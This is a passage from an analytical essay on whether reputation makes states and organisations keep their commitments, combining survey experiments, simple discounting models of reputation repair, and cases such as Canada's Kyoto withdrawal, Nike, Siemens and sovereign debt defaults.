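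The researchers told everyone in the relevant groups about the criticism, but real voters may never hear of it. They also asked whether people approved of what the government had done, not whether they would vote against it. The experiments do not show how partner governments would treat the United States in later negotiations.

They do not separate the effect of the broken promise from that of the poor performance either, because the United States had made the same promise in every version. An earlier set of experiments comes closer to the comparison missing from the research on companies. Tingley (2019) reports in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* that Americans were much more supportive of policies to control emissions when the government had joined the Paris Agreement than when it had not. So a promise seems to change what voters want from their government, even when no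 court can enforce it.

### Whether distrust spreads to other fields

Downs and Jones expect states to have a separate reputation in each field, while Guzman expects distrust to spread from one field to others, but more weakly to those less related to it. In October and November 2016, a researcher tested these views with matching surveys of 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans.

The Americans read that South Korea had signed a security treaty with the United States and promised not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some read that it had kept this promise, and others read that it had tortured captured North Korean agents. They then judged how likely South Korea was to keep a new agreement to protect historical monuments in wartime. The South Koreans read the same story and guessed what Americans would believe.

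The breach lowered Americans' confidence in the new agreement by 23 percentage points. South Koreans also expected Americans to trust their country less, by 13 points. Differences in translation make it unwise to compare the two figures directly.

The researcher then told other participants about the torture but varied the subject of the new agreement. Americans trusted South Korea least on another treaty about prisoners. They trusted it about 5 points more on monuments, and a further 10 points more on trade tariffs. South Koreans expected trust to rise by about 6 points from prisoners to monuments but not significantly from monuments to tariffs, so they underestimated how much more Americans would trust them on trade than on monuments.

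The surveys do not show that Americans kept trade entirely separate. They have no baseline for trade, because no participant judged a tariff agreement after reading that South Korea had kept its word. If Americans would trust a law-abiding South Korea equally on tariffs and monuments, the torture reduced their trust by about 13 points on tariffs, compared with 23 on monuments and 28 on prisoners. That would look more like Guzman's ripples than sealed compartments. If they think tariff promises are easier to keep, the loss of trust on tariffs could be greater than 13 points. However, participants' written reasons gave some support to the idea that they saw trade as separate.

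The South Koreans' pessimism may also be peculiar to them. Their country depends on the United States for its defence, so they have more reason than most to worry about what Americans think. The surveys covered members of the public, whereas trade negotiators may know much better how far a country's treatment of prisoners predicts what it will do about tariffs.

### Why a mistaken fear can still deter

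A government deciding whether to break a promise can act only on the loss it expects, which may be larger than the loss it would suffer. In the earlier example, a government that broke its promise would gain 50 and lose 36 if only partners in the same field reacted. A government that knew this would break its promise, but one that wrongly believed every partner would react would expect to lose 180 and so would keep its promise.

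A government that overestimates how severely other states would punish a broken promise can go on making that mistake for a long time, because if it never breaks a promise, it never finds out how mild the response would be. Voters who make the same mistake can also hold a government to its promises if it needs their support. The political scientist Shiping Tang has described a similar pattern among leaders, who constantly worry that others will judge them on their past conduct in crises but do not judge other states that way.

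This kind of deterrent is fragile, however, because if one government breaks a promise and goes unpunished, all the others can learn that they had been too cautious. Exaggerated fear may also encourage a government to hide a breach rather than avoid one, as Daugirdas would expect.

### Whether distrust outlasts the government

The alliance data in the appendix suggest that a state's chance of gaining an alliance drops immediately after a violation and then recovers over about 15 years. Most elected governments do not last that long, so their successors seem to inherit part of the damage.

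If the annual penalty of 20 in the earlier example shrinks evenly to nothing over 15 years, the total loss is worth about 94 today instead of 180. The expected loss still exceeds a gain of 50 if the chance of discovery is above 53 per cent, and deserting an ally in wartime is hard to hide. But, as Brewster would expect, the loss does not deter a government with only two years left in office.

It is less clear whether partners blame the leader or the country. In a smaller sample of 2,217 observations, a leader's own record predicted new alliances at least as well as the state's record. LeVeck and Narang tested the two records separately, so their results do not show which one partners cared about. Goldfien and colleagues note that scholars increasingly agree that states and leaders each have a reputation. The recovery over 15 years may therefore happen because partners forget, or because the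 leader they distrusted has left office.

### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

Canada promised under the Kyoto Protocol that its emissions from 2008 to 2012 would average 6 per cent below their 1990 level. By 2011 they were far above that target, and in December the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the protocol. He said that meeting the target could mean paying other countries about C$14 billion, and that the protocol could not work because it did not bind the two largest emitters, China and the United States. Morse and Pratt call this kind of justification "international reputation management".

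Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol did not breach it, because members could leave at a year's notice. The withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the end of the period in which Canada was going to miss its emissions target.

Canada received plenty of criticism, but no government imposed sanctions on it. The European Union, one of Kyoto's strongest supporters, finished negotiating a trade agreement in 2014 with the same Canadian government that had left Kyoto. Canada joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 and chose its own target, like every other member. It failed to win a seat on the UN Security Council in 2020, but it had also failed in 2010, before it left Kyoto, so the second loss was not clearly a penalty for leaving.

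So nobody can confidently attribute a measurable loss to the withdrawal from Kyoto. This fits the idea that states judge each other separately on trade and on the environment. It does not rule out a smaller penalty, since European negotiators could have asked for slightly better terms without explaining why. Kyoto was also a poor test of whether states punish a broken environmental promise in their other environmental dealings, for the reasons Brewster gave about excluding polluters.

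### The United States and the Paris Agreement

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement's rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, and President Biden brought the country back in on 19 February 2021, so the first absence lasted 107 days. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That month his administration also announced that it would leave the UN climate convention, the older treaty under which the agreement was made. Canada, by contrast, has stayed in the Paris Agreement.

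The United States has certainly lost its vote on the agreement's rules, but any country that left would lose it, whatever its reputation. When the United States returned in 2021, the other members had no power to demand stricter terms or a period of good behaviour. Biden promised to cut emissions to about half their 2005 level by 2030, and this target had the same standing under the agreement as any other country's.

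Any wider loss of trust in the United States is hard to trace to its withdrawals from the Paris Agreement. Under Trump it was also raising tariffs on its allies and quarrelling with them about defence spending, and either would make them warier. Allies probably learned less from the second withdrawal than from the first, because Trump had already withdrawn once and had said he would do it again.

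The damage may fall mainly on future presidents who want other countries to believe them. A partner has little reason to make an expensive concession today in return for American emissions cuts in 2035 if the next president can cancel them. Researchers could check whether other countries offer less when the United States returns, but in 2021 each country was setting its own target anyway, so there was no bargain in which to measure the difference.

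### Why high compliance proves little

States choose which promises to make, and this distorts almost all the evidence. Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states honour their alliance commitments in war about 75 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate how far promises bind. Forming an alliance demands a lot of a state, so leaders tend to form those they expect to honour, and many of the states that fought for an ally might have done so without a treaty. Similarly, Guzman's promise between Iceland and Lesotho would have a compliance rate of 100 per cent, even though it would not change what either state did.

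States can also choose promises that are easier to keep. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds examined alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003. Alliances among democracies were more likely than others to require members to consult each other instead of committing them in advance to fight. The researchers argue that democratic leaders choose promises they can keep because they face serious consequences for breaking their word.

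That argument makes compliance less impressive, but it is also some evidence that reputation matters, because nobody would need to word a promise carefully if breaking it had no consequences. But the punishment leaders fear may come from their own voters rather than from other states, and that fear seems to make them promise less as well as keep more of what they promise.

Selection also distorts the evidence on punishment, but in the other direction. Suppose a hundred governments could each gain 50 by breaking a promise, and any breach would become public. Half would lose 20 in reputation and half would lose 180. Only those facing the smaller loss break their promises, so a researcher who studies the breaches finds an average penalty of 20. The average across all hundred governments would be 100, but the researcher never observes the larger penalties because they deterred the breaches. The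 mild treatment of Canada may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen to a country whose partners cared more and had better ways to respond.

### Evidence that would help

Researchers would learn most from breaches that happened more or less by chance, and close elections come nearest to providing these. If one candidate says she will abandon an agreement and her opponent says he will keep it, a few thousand votes can decide whether the country breaks its word. Comparing many countries where such a candidate narrowly won with many where she narrowly lost would remove much of the other difference between states that break promises and states that keep them.

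Researchers would then need to record the terms partners demanded before and after the breach, such as how much inspection they wanted or how much they asked for in advance, both in the same field and in unrelated ones. If the terms became harsher only in the same field, Downs and Jones would be right. If they eased as soon as a new government took office, partners would have been judging the leader rather than the country. A survey of trade negotiators, with a comparison group told that the other state had kept its word, would also show whether professionals distrust a promise-breaker on tariffs even if they say they keep such matters separate.

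## Whether an organisation with a bad reputation has less reason to comply

Guzman remarks that a state with a poor record in some field has little reputation to protect there. This sounds plausible, since partners who already expect a state to break its environmental promises would hardly think less of it after one more breach. If the same is true of organisations, reputation would restrain an organisation only until its first big scandal.

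His own model also supports the opposite conclusion, because observers in it revise their opinion of a state only when it surprises them. In the serious oil shortage, the trusted member could only lose standing and the distrusted member could only gain it. So a distrusted organisation has less to lose from breaking a commitment and more to gain from keeping it.

These two effects could cancel out. Suppose being trusted is worth 60 more to a member than being distrusted, and a single unexpected act changes everyone's mind. The trusted member then loses 60 by keeping its oil and the distrusted member gains 60 by sharing, so both have the same incentive to share. A bad reputation weakens that incentive only if trust is regained more slowly, or less certainly, than it was lost.

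Distrusted states may also rarely take the chance to surprise people because, in Guzman's model, a bad reputation is often accurate. The distrusted member would give up no more than 20, because it expected only four more negotiations. Sharing its oil would mean giving up 40, so it would have to expect more than eight. Its situation would have to change first, for example through a new government that wants more agreements.

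A distrusted member can at least start to rebuild its reputation in small steps. If it shares oil at a cost of 25, it does more than anyone expected of it, though a trusted member would earn no credit for doing the same. But this shows only that it will give up 25 to keep its word, so its partners still have no reason to rely on it when the cost is 40.

### What it is worth to be trusted again

In the earlier example, an organisation could gain 50 by breaking a pledge, but if discovered it would lose 20 a year for ever, worth 180. Suppose it broke the pledge, and its reputation is now so poor that it would lose only a further 2 a year, worth 18, if another breach were discovered. If it can again gain 50 by breaking a pledge, the loss of 18 will not deter it, even if discovery is certain.

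But keeping the pledge this time might win back the other 18 a year. If the better treatment begins in the fourth year, it is worth 18 × 0.9⁴ / 0.1, or about 118 today. Let $q$ be the chance that the audience responds in this way. If discovery of a breach is certain, the organisation keeps its pledge when

$$18 + 118q > 50$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 27 per cent. The necessary chance rises quickly if the audience takes longer to come round:

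| Year in which better treatment begins | Value today | Chance of restoration needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 162 | 20% |
| 4 | 118 | 27% |
| 8 | 77 | 41% |
| 12 | 51 | 63% |
| 17 | 30 | Not enough even if certain |

Here the distrusted organisation always has less to lose than it had when people trusted it. Even if complying were certain to restore its reputation in the fourth year, the organisation would have 136 to lose instead of 180, because it misses three years of better treatment whether or not it complies.

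The comparison can reverse if audiences readily forgive organisations they like. If they excused a trusted organisation's first breach half the time, its expected loss would be 90. A distrusted organisation with more than a 61 per cent chance of restoration would then have the stronger reason to comply.

Repairing a reputation also usually takes more than one good deed. Suppose the organisation could gain 20 by breaking its pledge this year and 20 again in each of the next three years, and that any breach would end its chance of restoration. A chance of under 2 per cent is enough to outweigh a single gain of 20. The four gains together are worth about 69, and outweighing them takes a chance of 43 per cent.

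Leaders who will soon be gone have even less reason to make these sacrifices. A government with two years left gives no weight to better treatment that begins in the fourth year. It counts only the further damage a breach would do before it leaves office, which is about 3, so it breaches and gains 50. If its reputation had been good, it would have lost about 34 in that time by breaching, so it would have given up a gain of 30 to protect that reputation, but not a gain of 50.

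### Why nobody may notice good conduct

An organisation's chance of restoring its reputation depends on whether people find out that it has improved. Levine (2021) explains in *The Reputation Trap* that they may not, because people who distrust a business stop dealing with it, and few of them will then learn if it becomes honest.

In his model, an organisation decides in each period whether to behave honestly, and honesty costs it something. Customers can't see this choice when they decide whether to deal with the organisation. If they deal with it, the next customers learn for certain how it behaved. If they stay away, the next customers are less likely to find out.

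Suppose that having customers is worth 10 a year to a business and that honesty costs it 6. A trusted, honest business then makes 4 a year. If income loses 10% of its value for each year it is delayed, the income from next year onwards is worth 36 today. A business with a good reputation therefore stays honest, because spending 6 now secures future income worth 36.

An identical business with a bad name would also have to pay 6 this year. But if the chance that anyone notices its honesty is only one in ten, it is paying 6 for a one-in-ten chance of 36, which is worth 3.6. So it stays dishonest and deserves its bad name. This is the reputation trap. The general condition for honesty is

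$$c < p \times \frac{\delta(1-c)}{1-\delta}$$

where $c$ is the cost of honesty as a share of the benefit of having customers, $\delta$ is the value of a payoff next year relative to one today, and $p$ is the chance that honest conduct becomes known. For a trusted business $p$ is 1. For the distrusted business in the example to become honest, $p$ would have to be above one in six.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a business's conduct is noticed. If honesty costs less than about 4.7, the business will be honest whatever its reputation. If honesty costs more than 9, no business will be honest for the sake of its reputation. Between those figures, a business will be honest to keep a good reputation but not to rebuild a bad one.

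Other economists had already shown that such traps could exist, but in their models many other outcomes were equally possible. Levine shows that for part of this range the trap is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of conduct that neither side could improve on by acting differently. In the example, that part runs from a cost of about 5 to 9. He gets this result by allowing for rare periods when circumstances force an organisation to be honest, or prevent it from being honest, regardless of the effect on its reputation.

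A business that goes through a bad period gets a bad reputation and keeps it long after the cause has gone. If customers hear nothing about the business, they infer that earlier customers stayed away, and they stay away too. The business recovers only when something other than concern for its reputation makes it honest for long enough that people notice. After that, it benefits from staying honest. Two otherwise identical organisations can therefore behave quite differently because of something that happened to their predecessors.

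The trap also depends on the timing of decisions. It does not arise if customers can see how the organisation is behaving before they decide whether to deal with it. It also does not arise if the organisation can see that customers have come back before it decides how to behave, because it will then behave honestly to keep them, and they can return knowing this. So a partner may be able to end the trap by openly offering a second chance, if the organisation is patient enough to value it.

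Repairing a reputation is probably easier in Levine's model than in reality, because customers in the model know only what they heard about the previous period. A single good report therefore restores a reputation completely. Customers with longer memories would want more evidence, which would make the trap harder to escape.

His explanation fits lenders, customers and treaty partners better than it fits journalists and campaigners, who often watch an organisation more closely after a scandal. The UN's critics distrusted its account of the cholera outbreak in Haiti, but they kept following the case. A company with a bad name may therefore face more scrutiny than its rivals. But reporters looking for a breach may have little to report if they don't find one.

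### Whether audiences hear about successes or failures

In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) show that a firm with a bad reputation may either work harder than one with a good reputation or give up, depending on the kind of news its audience receives.

In one model, a firm sells a product that is either good or bad. From time to time the product becomes outdated, and the firm's recent investment determines how likely the replacement is to be good. Customers see neither the investment nor the quality. They pay according to how likely they think the product is to be good, and this belief is the firm's reputation.

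If customers learn only from breakthroughs that a bad product could never achieve, such as a successful trial in biotechnology, firms with bad reputations have the most to gain from investing. A breakthrough convinces everyone that the product is good, whatever they thought before. It therefore raises a firm's reputation by 90 points if customers had thought the product 10 per cent likely to be good, but by only 10 points if they had thought it 90 per cent likely. Firms with very good reputations stop investing until their reputation has slipped, and then start again.

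If customers instead learn only from breakdowns that a good product would never suffer, such as exploding batteries, one breakdown destroys the firm's reputation. A firm at 90 per cent loses 90 points, while a firm at 10 per cent loses only 10. The firms with the best reputations therefore have the most reason to invest, and those below some threshold don't invest at all. Over time, reputations move towards one extreme or the other.

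That threshold depends partly on what customers expect. If they think that firms with a 40 per cent reputation have given up, such a firm will see its reputation fall however hard it works, so it may as well give up. If they think these firms are still trying, its reputation will rise, and it will have something to protect. Either belief can therefore turn out to be correct, and a damaged firm could fare differently in two industries with the same costs and the same kind of news.

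In an earlier draft from January 2010, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that eBay sellers became more likely to receive further bad reviews, and to leave the site, after receiving one. This is consistent with sellers no longer trying once they had lost their good name. But some sellers may have been bad all along, and the first complaint only revealed it. Others may have decided to leave and stopped caring before the bad review arrived.

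The draft also shows that making a reputation easier to repair can give firms less reason to protect it. If a breakdown ruins a firm's reputation permanently, a firm with a good reputation will take great care to avoid one. If audiences also start to hear about breakthroughs, a ruined firm can recover, so firms have less reason to avoid ruin. In some cases all firms then stop investing. In the numerical example, a better chance of restoration gives a distrusted organisation more reason to comply, but it also reduces the loss that a trusted organisation expects from its first breach.

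### A promise not to cause harm

Most pledges not to do something resemble the case in which audiences learn from breakdowns, because newspapers report that a company has employed children or poisoned a river but rarely report that it has not. If this comparison is right, organisations with good reputations have the most reason to keep such pledges, and those with bad reputations have the least.

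China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is an extreme example. Every year without Chinese nuclear use is consistent with the promise, but in most of those years China probably would not have used nuclear weapons even without the promise. Observers who distrust the promise therefore learn very little from decades of compliance.

A clean record is stronger evidence of care if a careless organisation would soon have been in trouble. Suppose an audience thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a chemical company is careful, and that careful companies never have serious leaks. If careless companies have one leak a year on average, three years without one should raise that belief to about 83 per cent. If they average one every twenty years, the same record should raise it to less than 23 per cent. A distrusted company can therefore rebuild its reputation by avoiding small, frequent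 failures, but avoiding rare disasters will take too long to convince people. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's draft has a similar result, in which a firm can regain customers' trust by avoiding breakdowns, even if customers initially assumed it had given up, provided that breakdowns reveal a bad product quickly enough.

Relying on clean records has another drawback, because an organisation that breaks its pledge without anyone noticing also has one. Return to the gain of 50, and suppose now that the chance of discovering a breach is one in two. If the audience forgives any organisation that it has not caught, a successful cheat is as likely to win back its standing as an honest organisation. Breaking the pledge puts the restored standing at risk only half the time, and the condition becomes

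$$0.5 \times (18 + 118q) > 50$$

The organisation now keeps its pledge only if the chance of restoration is above 69 per cent. But if the audience restores its trust only after an inspector has confirmed that the organisation complied, a cheat cannot win it back at all. The condition is then

$$0.5 \times 18 + 118q > 50$$

and a chance of 35 per cent is enough.

A distrusted organisation that means to keep its word therefore has good reason to make promises that people can see it keep. A shoe company that promises to employ nobody under 18 can also promise to let inspectors into every factory by a certain date. Keeping the second promise produces good news, although until the inspectors report, the news is only that inspections are taking place. Daugirdas's proposal that the UN should judge governments by how they respond to allegations works in a similar way. A government can point to its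 prosecutions of offenders, but if it prevents abuse, it can point only to an absence of complaints.

Some pledges already produce this kind of evidence. A company that promises to cut its emissions by 30 per cent can publish a figure that an auditor can check, and a bank can show that it has paid the compensation it promised. An organisation with a damaged reputation may therefore be more careless about some pledges than others.

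### When an organisation can lose its record

An organisation may prefer to get rid of its bad record rather than make up for it. A company can delete reviews, change its name, or stop reporting on an old target and announce a new one, as Finnair did.

If firms can easily erase their records, a good reputation can lose its value for all of them. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) explains that customers cannot tell a new firm from one that has erased its record, so they are suspicious of both. An honest firm can prove itself only by building a long record of good conduct, and it gets poor terms in the meantime. Even a small proportion of firms that cheat and erase the evidence can eliminate all the gains from building a reputation. Once customers have decided that a firm is dishonest, it also has no reason to supply good quality, since it can erase its record instead.

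In *Censorship and reputation*, Hauser finds that a limited ability to hide bad news can be useful. For example, a restaurant that has a few bad evenings soon after it opens may never recover from the reviews. If it can hide some of them, it stays in business and still has a reputation worth protecting. Hiding every bad review would cost more than serving decent food, so a patient restaurant improves.

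This only works because the restaurant has to keep putting effort into hiding the reviews. Burying a single report on a serious breach may take much less effort than preventing the next one. Diners also learn about the food by eating it, whereas dealing with the UN does not show the public whether peacekeepers abuse children. Hauser's result is therefore a weak defence of secrecy about harm to outsiders.

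### When theory predicts repair and when it predicts giving up

Real news is seldom as conclusive as a breakthrough or breakdown in the simplest models. A careful manufacturer may occasionally sell a faulty battery, and a careless one may go years without being found out. In that case, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that if investment is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which firms with bad or middling reputations invest in quality and only those with the very best slacken. A firm that everyone admires has little to fear from one piece of bad news, because customers will put it down to bad luck. A firm near the bottom gains little from investing at first, but if customers believe that it is trying, its reputation will rise to a level where further news makes more difference.

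For some kinds of news this is the only possible pattern. In the draft, that depends on a condition called HOPE, which requires that a firm's reputation have some chance of rising even while customers believe the firm has stopped trying. Without that chance, firms can get stuck with the worst reputation. A firm with one failure may then work especially hard, because another would leave it stuck there, while a firm with several failures stops trying.

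Organisations close to collapse are harder to predict. The draft suggests that a firm invests less as it nears going out of business, since it will probably not survive to benefit. In a later paper, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that this depends on how the firm learns whether its investment has succeeded. A firm that can see success at once has a strong reason to make a last effort, provided that success is enough to keep it in business. The reason is much weaker if the firm has to wait to learn this from the market.

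| | Repair is more likely if | Giving up is more likely if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of keeping the pledge | It is small compared with the value of being trusted | It takes most of that value |
| The audience | It still deals with the organisation or checks on it | It has left and stopped paying attention |
| What the audience can learn | It can confirm good conduct, or carelessness would soon show | It hears only about rare failures |
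| Past failures | There has been one | There have been several |
| The people in charge | They expect to be there when trust returns | They will leave before then |
| Who benefits from better conduct | The organisation itself | Mostly others, because it shares its reputation with a whole industry |

These conditions can hold for some of an organisation's commitments and not for others. Suppose an oil company has had a serious spill. Its lenders still read its accounts every quarter, so it can quickly regain their trust by meeting its financial targets. The public will hear about another spill, but not about one that better maintenance prevented. The company therefore has good reason to keep its promises to lenders and much less reason to keep its promise to prevent spills, even though the spill ruined its reputation. If the theory is right, organisations with damaged reputations should become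 more reliable mainly on pledges that outsiders can check, and researchers should study those pledges separately.

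## What organisations did after their reputation was damaged

Companies that have published false accounts often work hard to repair their reputation. In *Reputation Repair After a Serious Restatement*, Chakravarthy, DeHaan and Rajgopal (2014) studied 94 companies that had made a serious correction to their accounts, known as a restatement. They found 1,765 reputation-building actions in press releases from these companies and from similar ones. After their restatements, the 94 companies took such actions more often than the comparison groups did.

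The false accounts had misled investors and lenders, but the companies also tried to win over other people. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Ed deHaan*, an account of the same research, names customers, employees and local communities among them. Share prices rose in response to actions aimed at either set of people, and rose more than in the comparison groups. This fits the prediction that an organisation gains more from good conduct when people distrust it.

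A press release shows what a company announced, not whether it kept its promises. Chakravarthy and colleagues also found that the companies' financial reports became more credible after these actions, but the companies that could afford a community programme may already have been recovering.

Investors also took a long time to believe such companies again. *Companies lose credibility for 3 years after material earnings restatements* (2014), a summary from Singapore Management University, describes research on how strongly investors respond to a company's profit figures. After a company restated its earnings to correct irregularities rather than honest mistakes, investors responded less strongly to its figures for 11 quarters. A company that became honest the day after its restatement would therefore have had to wait almost three years for investors to respond to good results as strongly as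 before.

### Carmakers with good, bad and middling reputations

Recalls of faulty cars are better evidence of conduct than press releases. In a 2006 study of the US car market, Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild found that recalls hurt well-regarded carmakers more than poorly regarded ones, and that only severe recalls reduced sales. As in Guzman's model, buyers who already expect a car to be unreliable learn little from a recall, so a carmaker with a bad reputation had less to lose.

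In *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, Rhee (2009) examined whether carmakers with damaged reputations took less care. He measured each carmaker's reputation by the faults that owners had reported to the magazine *Consumer Reports* over the previous five years, and compared it with the number of recalls from 1975 to 1999. He allowed for differences such as market share and model range.

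Carmakers with middling reputations had the most recalls. Rhee estimates that a carmaker with an average reputation had about 15 per cent more severe recalls than one with a fairly poor reputation, and about 20 per cent more than one with a fairly good reputation. Rhee suggests that carmakers with poor reputations see an urgent problem when they compare themselves with their rivals, while those with good reputations worry about falling below their own past standard. On this account, carmakers in the middle see neither problem clearly enough to act.

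This is evidence against the idea that a bad reputation makes companies give up. But Rhee studied reputations built up over years, not sudden falls after a scandal. A company can also have few recalls because it is slow to look for faults or admit them, which would fit the third view.

Carmakers seem to have tried harder to prevent the severe faults that reduced their sales. Companies with many recalls in one year tended to have many in the next, but this was not clearly true of severe recalls. Rhee thinks carmakers were more motivated to prevent the severe ones. If so, a company might work hard to keep the pledges its customers care about and neglect the others.

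In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US Deputy Attorney General, said that between 10 and 20 per cent of the Justice Department's significant criminal settlements with companies involved a company that had settled with it before. Whether this shows that disgraced companies stop trying to obey the law depends on how many companies have such a record. Suppose the true share of settlements is 15 per cent. Companies with a record would then settle almost nine times as often as the rest if they made up 2 per cent of all comparable companies, but no more often if they made up 15 per cent. Prosecutors may also watch them more closely, which would raise their share of settlements.

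### Cheap and costly repair

An apology takes little to make, so an organisation that intends to break its word again can apologise as easily as one that has reformed. In the earlier example, an organisation could gain 50 from another breach, while regaining its audience's trust was worth 118. If an organisation has to give up 1 to apologise and the apology restores trust, both kinds of organisation will apologise, and the audience can't use the apology to tell them apart.

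Now suppose the audience will trust the organisation again only if it pays 10 for an outside monitor who is certain to detect any breach. An organisation that hires the monitor ends up 108 better off if it keeps its pledge, but only 40 better off if it breaks it, because it gains 50 from the breach, pays 10 for the monitor and does not regain the audience's trust. The audience can therefore believe an organisation that accepts a monitor, as long as the monitor is competent and the organisation cannot control what the monitor publishes.

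Some expensive steps are less convincing. Dismissing a chief executive may cost a company a great deal, but it helps only if she caused the problem. If the company still pays its sales staff to win contracts at any price, her successor will probably face the same temptation. Giving up business is more persuasive when the company could have kept that business only by breaking its pledge. A company that closes its most profitable office because the office relied on bribes takes a loss for the old offence and also has less to gain from further bribery.

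### Nike

Nike first tried to repair its reputation cheaply, by adopting a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1992, the year before the CBS report on wages in Indonesia. In 1997 campaigners obtained a report by Nike's auditors, Ernst & Young, which described workers at a Vietnamese factory breathing dangerous amounts of a toxic solvent.

When Philip Knight raised the minimum age in 1998, he also promised to bring factory air quality up to American standards and to involve outside groups in monitoring. In 2005 Nike published the names and addresses of more than 700 factories that supplied it, so campaigners no longer had to ask the company where they were.

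Reputation probably explains most of this. Other companies, mostly in Asia, employed the workers, so American labour law gave Nike little reason to act. American law even discouraged openness for a time. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike in 1998, claiming that its public statements about working conditions were false advertising. Nike held back its corporate responsibility report during the case, which it settled in 2003 for $1.5 million.

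Working conditions at Nike's suppliers improved less reliably than the company's openness did. Richard Locke and two colleagues analysed inspections of more than 800 Nike suppliers between 1998 and 2005, and found that monitoring alone had produced limited results. Conditions improved considerably where Nike also helped suppliers to schedule their work and run their factories better. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found larger effects in Indonesia, where campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok led to substantial wage increases at the factories they targeted. The damage to Nike's reputation therefore helped some workers, but Nike needed to do more than inspect factories to keep its promises to the rest.

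### Siemens

Siemens, the German engineering company, reformed faster than Nike, but it faced far more legal pressure. It already had rules against bribery when German police searched its offices in November 2006. US authorities later concluded that Siemens had paid about $1.4 billion in bribes around the world.

Siemens's chairman, Heinrich von Pierer, and its chief executive, Klaus Kleinfeld, left during 2007. The company brought in a chief executive from outside for the first time, offered an amnesty to employees who came forward, and hired hundreds of people to enforce its rules. In December 2008 it agreed to pay US and German authorities about $1.6 billion and accepted an outside monitor, the former German finance minister Theo Waigel. The following year it agreed not to bid for World Bank contracts for two years.

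These steps were costly, but most of them also had a legal purpose. The monitor was a condition of the American settlement, and the pause in bidding was part of a settlement with the World Bank. Prosecutors reward companies that investigate themselves, so the amnesty could reduce the eventual fine. Siemens could also have lost its government contracts if it had been convicted of bribery, and it reduced that risk by pleading guilty to accounting offences instead.

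The changes in Siemens's leadership are harder to explain by law alone, because they came more than a year before the main settlement and no court had ordered them. But prosecutors were already investigating, and a new chief executive would have helped to persuade them that the company had changed. Siemens's conduct after Theo Waigel's term as compliance monitor ended in 2012 would be better evidence of how much it cared about its reputation, because it then had much less to gain from pleasing prosecutors.

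### Countries that stopped paying their debts

A government that defaults on a foreign loan breaks a contract rather than a voluntary commitment, but its creditors can seldom force it to pay. Economists and political scientists have therefore used these loans to study whether reputation makes governments keep their commitments.

In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a study of three centuries of lending, Michael Tomz argues that investors judge a government's conduct against its circumstances. Argentina kept paying its foreign creditors during the Depression of the 1930s, when most of Latin America defaulted. Investors had not expected this, so it improved Argentina's reputation, as Guzman's model would predict. Tomz also found that governments in default could regain access to loans by settling with their old creditors.

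Three decades of research had mostly suggested that lenders soon forgave a default. In *Sovereign Defaults* (2011; final version 2013), Cruces and Trebesch argue that this research missed the penalty by treating all defaults alike. They calculated creditors' losses in 180 debt settlements by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. The losses averaged 37 per cent but ranged from almost nothing to nearly everything.

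Countries that imposed larger losses had more trouble borrowing afterwards:

- When creditors lost less than 30 per cent, the country could borrow again after 2.3 years on average. When they lost more, it took 6.1 years.
- When creditors lost more than 60 per cent, the country had a better than even chance of still being unable to borrow after ten years.
- If creditors lost an extra 22 percentage points, the country paid about 1.5 points more interest in the first year after the settlement, and about 0.7 points more in the fourth and fifth years.

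The higher interest alone would not deter a government that wanted to impose a larger loss on its creditors. On a debt of $10 billion, an extra loss of 22 percentage points saves the country $2.2 billion. If it then borrowed another $10 billion, the extra interest would cost about $1.1 billion, assuming a rate 1.6 percentage points higher for seven years, which is near the top of the researchers' estimates. Being unable to borrow at all could cost it much more.

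Cruces and Trebesch admit that they cannot tell whether lenders were punishing these countries, had learned something about their reliability, or were doing neither. A country in a severe crisis may impose large losses on lenders and be a bad risk for years afterwards, even if its government is honest.

Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, used confidential World Bank data on 54,881 loans and bonds to see which creditors lent to countries again after a default. They found that half of all defaulting countries got a new private loan within nine months. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at a country's total debt, which can hide new loans. If a country borrows 100 from one bank while repaying 150 to others, its total debt falls, and it looks as though nobody will lend to it. Ecuador seemed to be shut out of borrowing from its default in 1999 until 2005, but both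 old and new creditors lent to it during that time.

After a country defaulted, on average more than half of its private creditors never lent to it again. New credit fell by 53 per cent on average and took more than a decade to recover fully. Much of the remaining credit came from lenders that specialise in troubled countries.

In Graf von Luckner and Horn's model, a country that has recently defaulted has more reason to default again because it has fewer lenders left to lose. But it can also rebuild its reputation by repaying the specialist lenders it still has, and other lenders gradually return if it keeps doing so. These specialists reduce the problem in Levine's reputation trap, where an organisation stays dishonest because too few people would notice if it reformed. However, few governments will still be in office when the recovery is complete.

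The model shows how the two effects could work together, but not which is stronger. The debt figures concern harm to the lenders themselves, who have good reason to remember it, so they are weak evidence of how a government would behave after breaking a promise to people who have nothing it needs.

### Governments accused of abuses

Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) examined how governments in 145 countries behaved after the UN, the news media or Amnesty International publicly criticised them over human rights between 1975 and 2000. Many improved political rights, for example by holding elections, but they seldom reduced killings and torture, and some increased them.

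She offers two explanations. A president can call an election but may not be able to control the police. Other governments make up for one concession by becoming more brutal elsewhere, for example by holding the election their critics wanted and then terrorising the opposition to win it. Foreigners can also observe an election much more easily than what happens in a prison, so a government that wants to improve its reputation has more reason to hold an election than to stop torture.

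Criticism may not have caused the increases in violence. Critics tend to speak up when a situation is getting worse, and it might have kept getting worse if they had said nothing. Even so, because improvement and abuse occurred together, researchers could mistake a government's most visible reform for a general change in its conduct.

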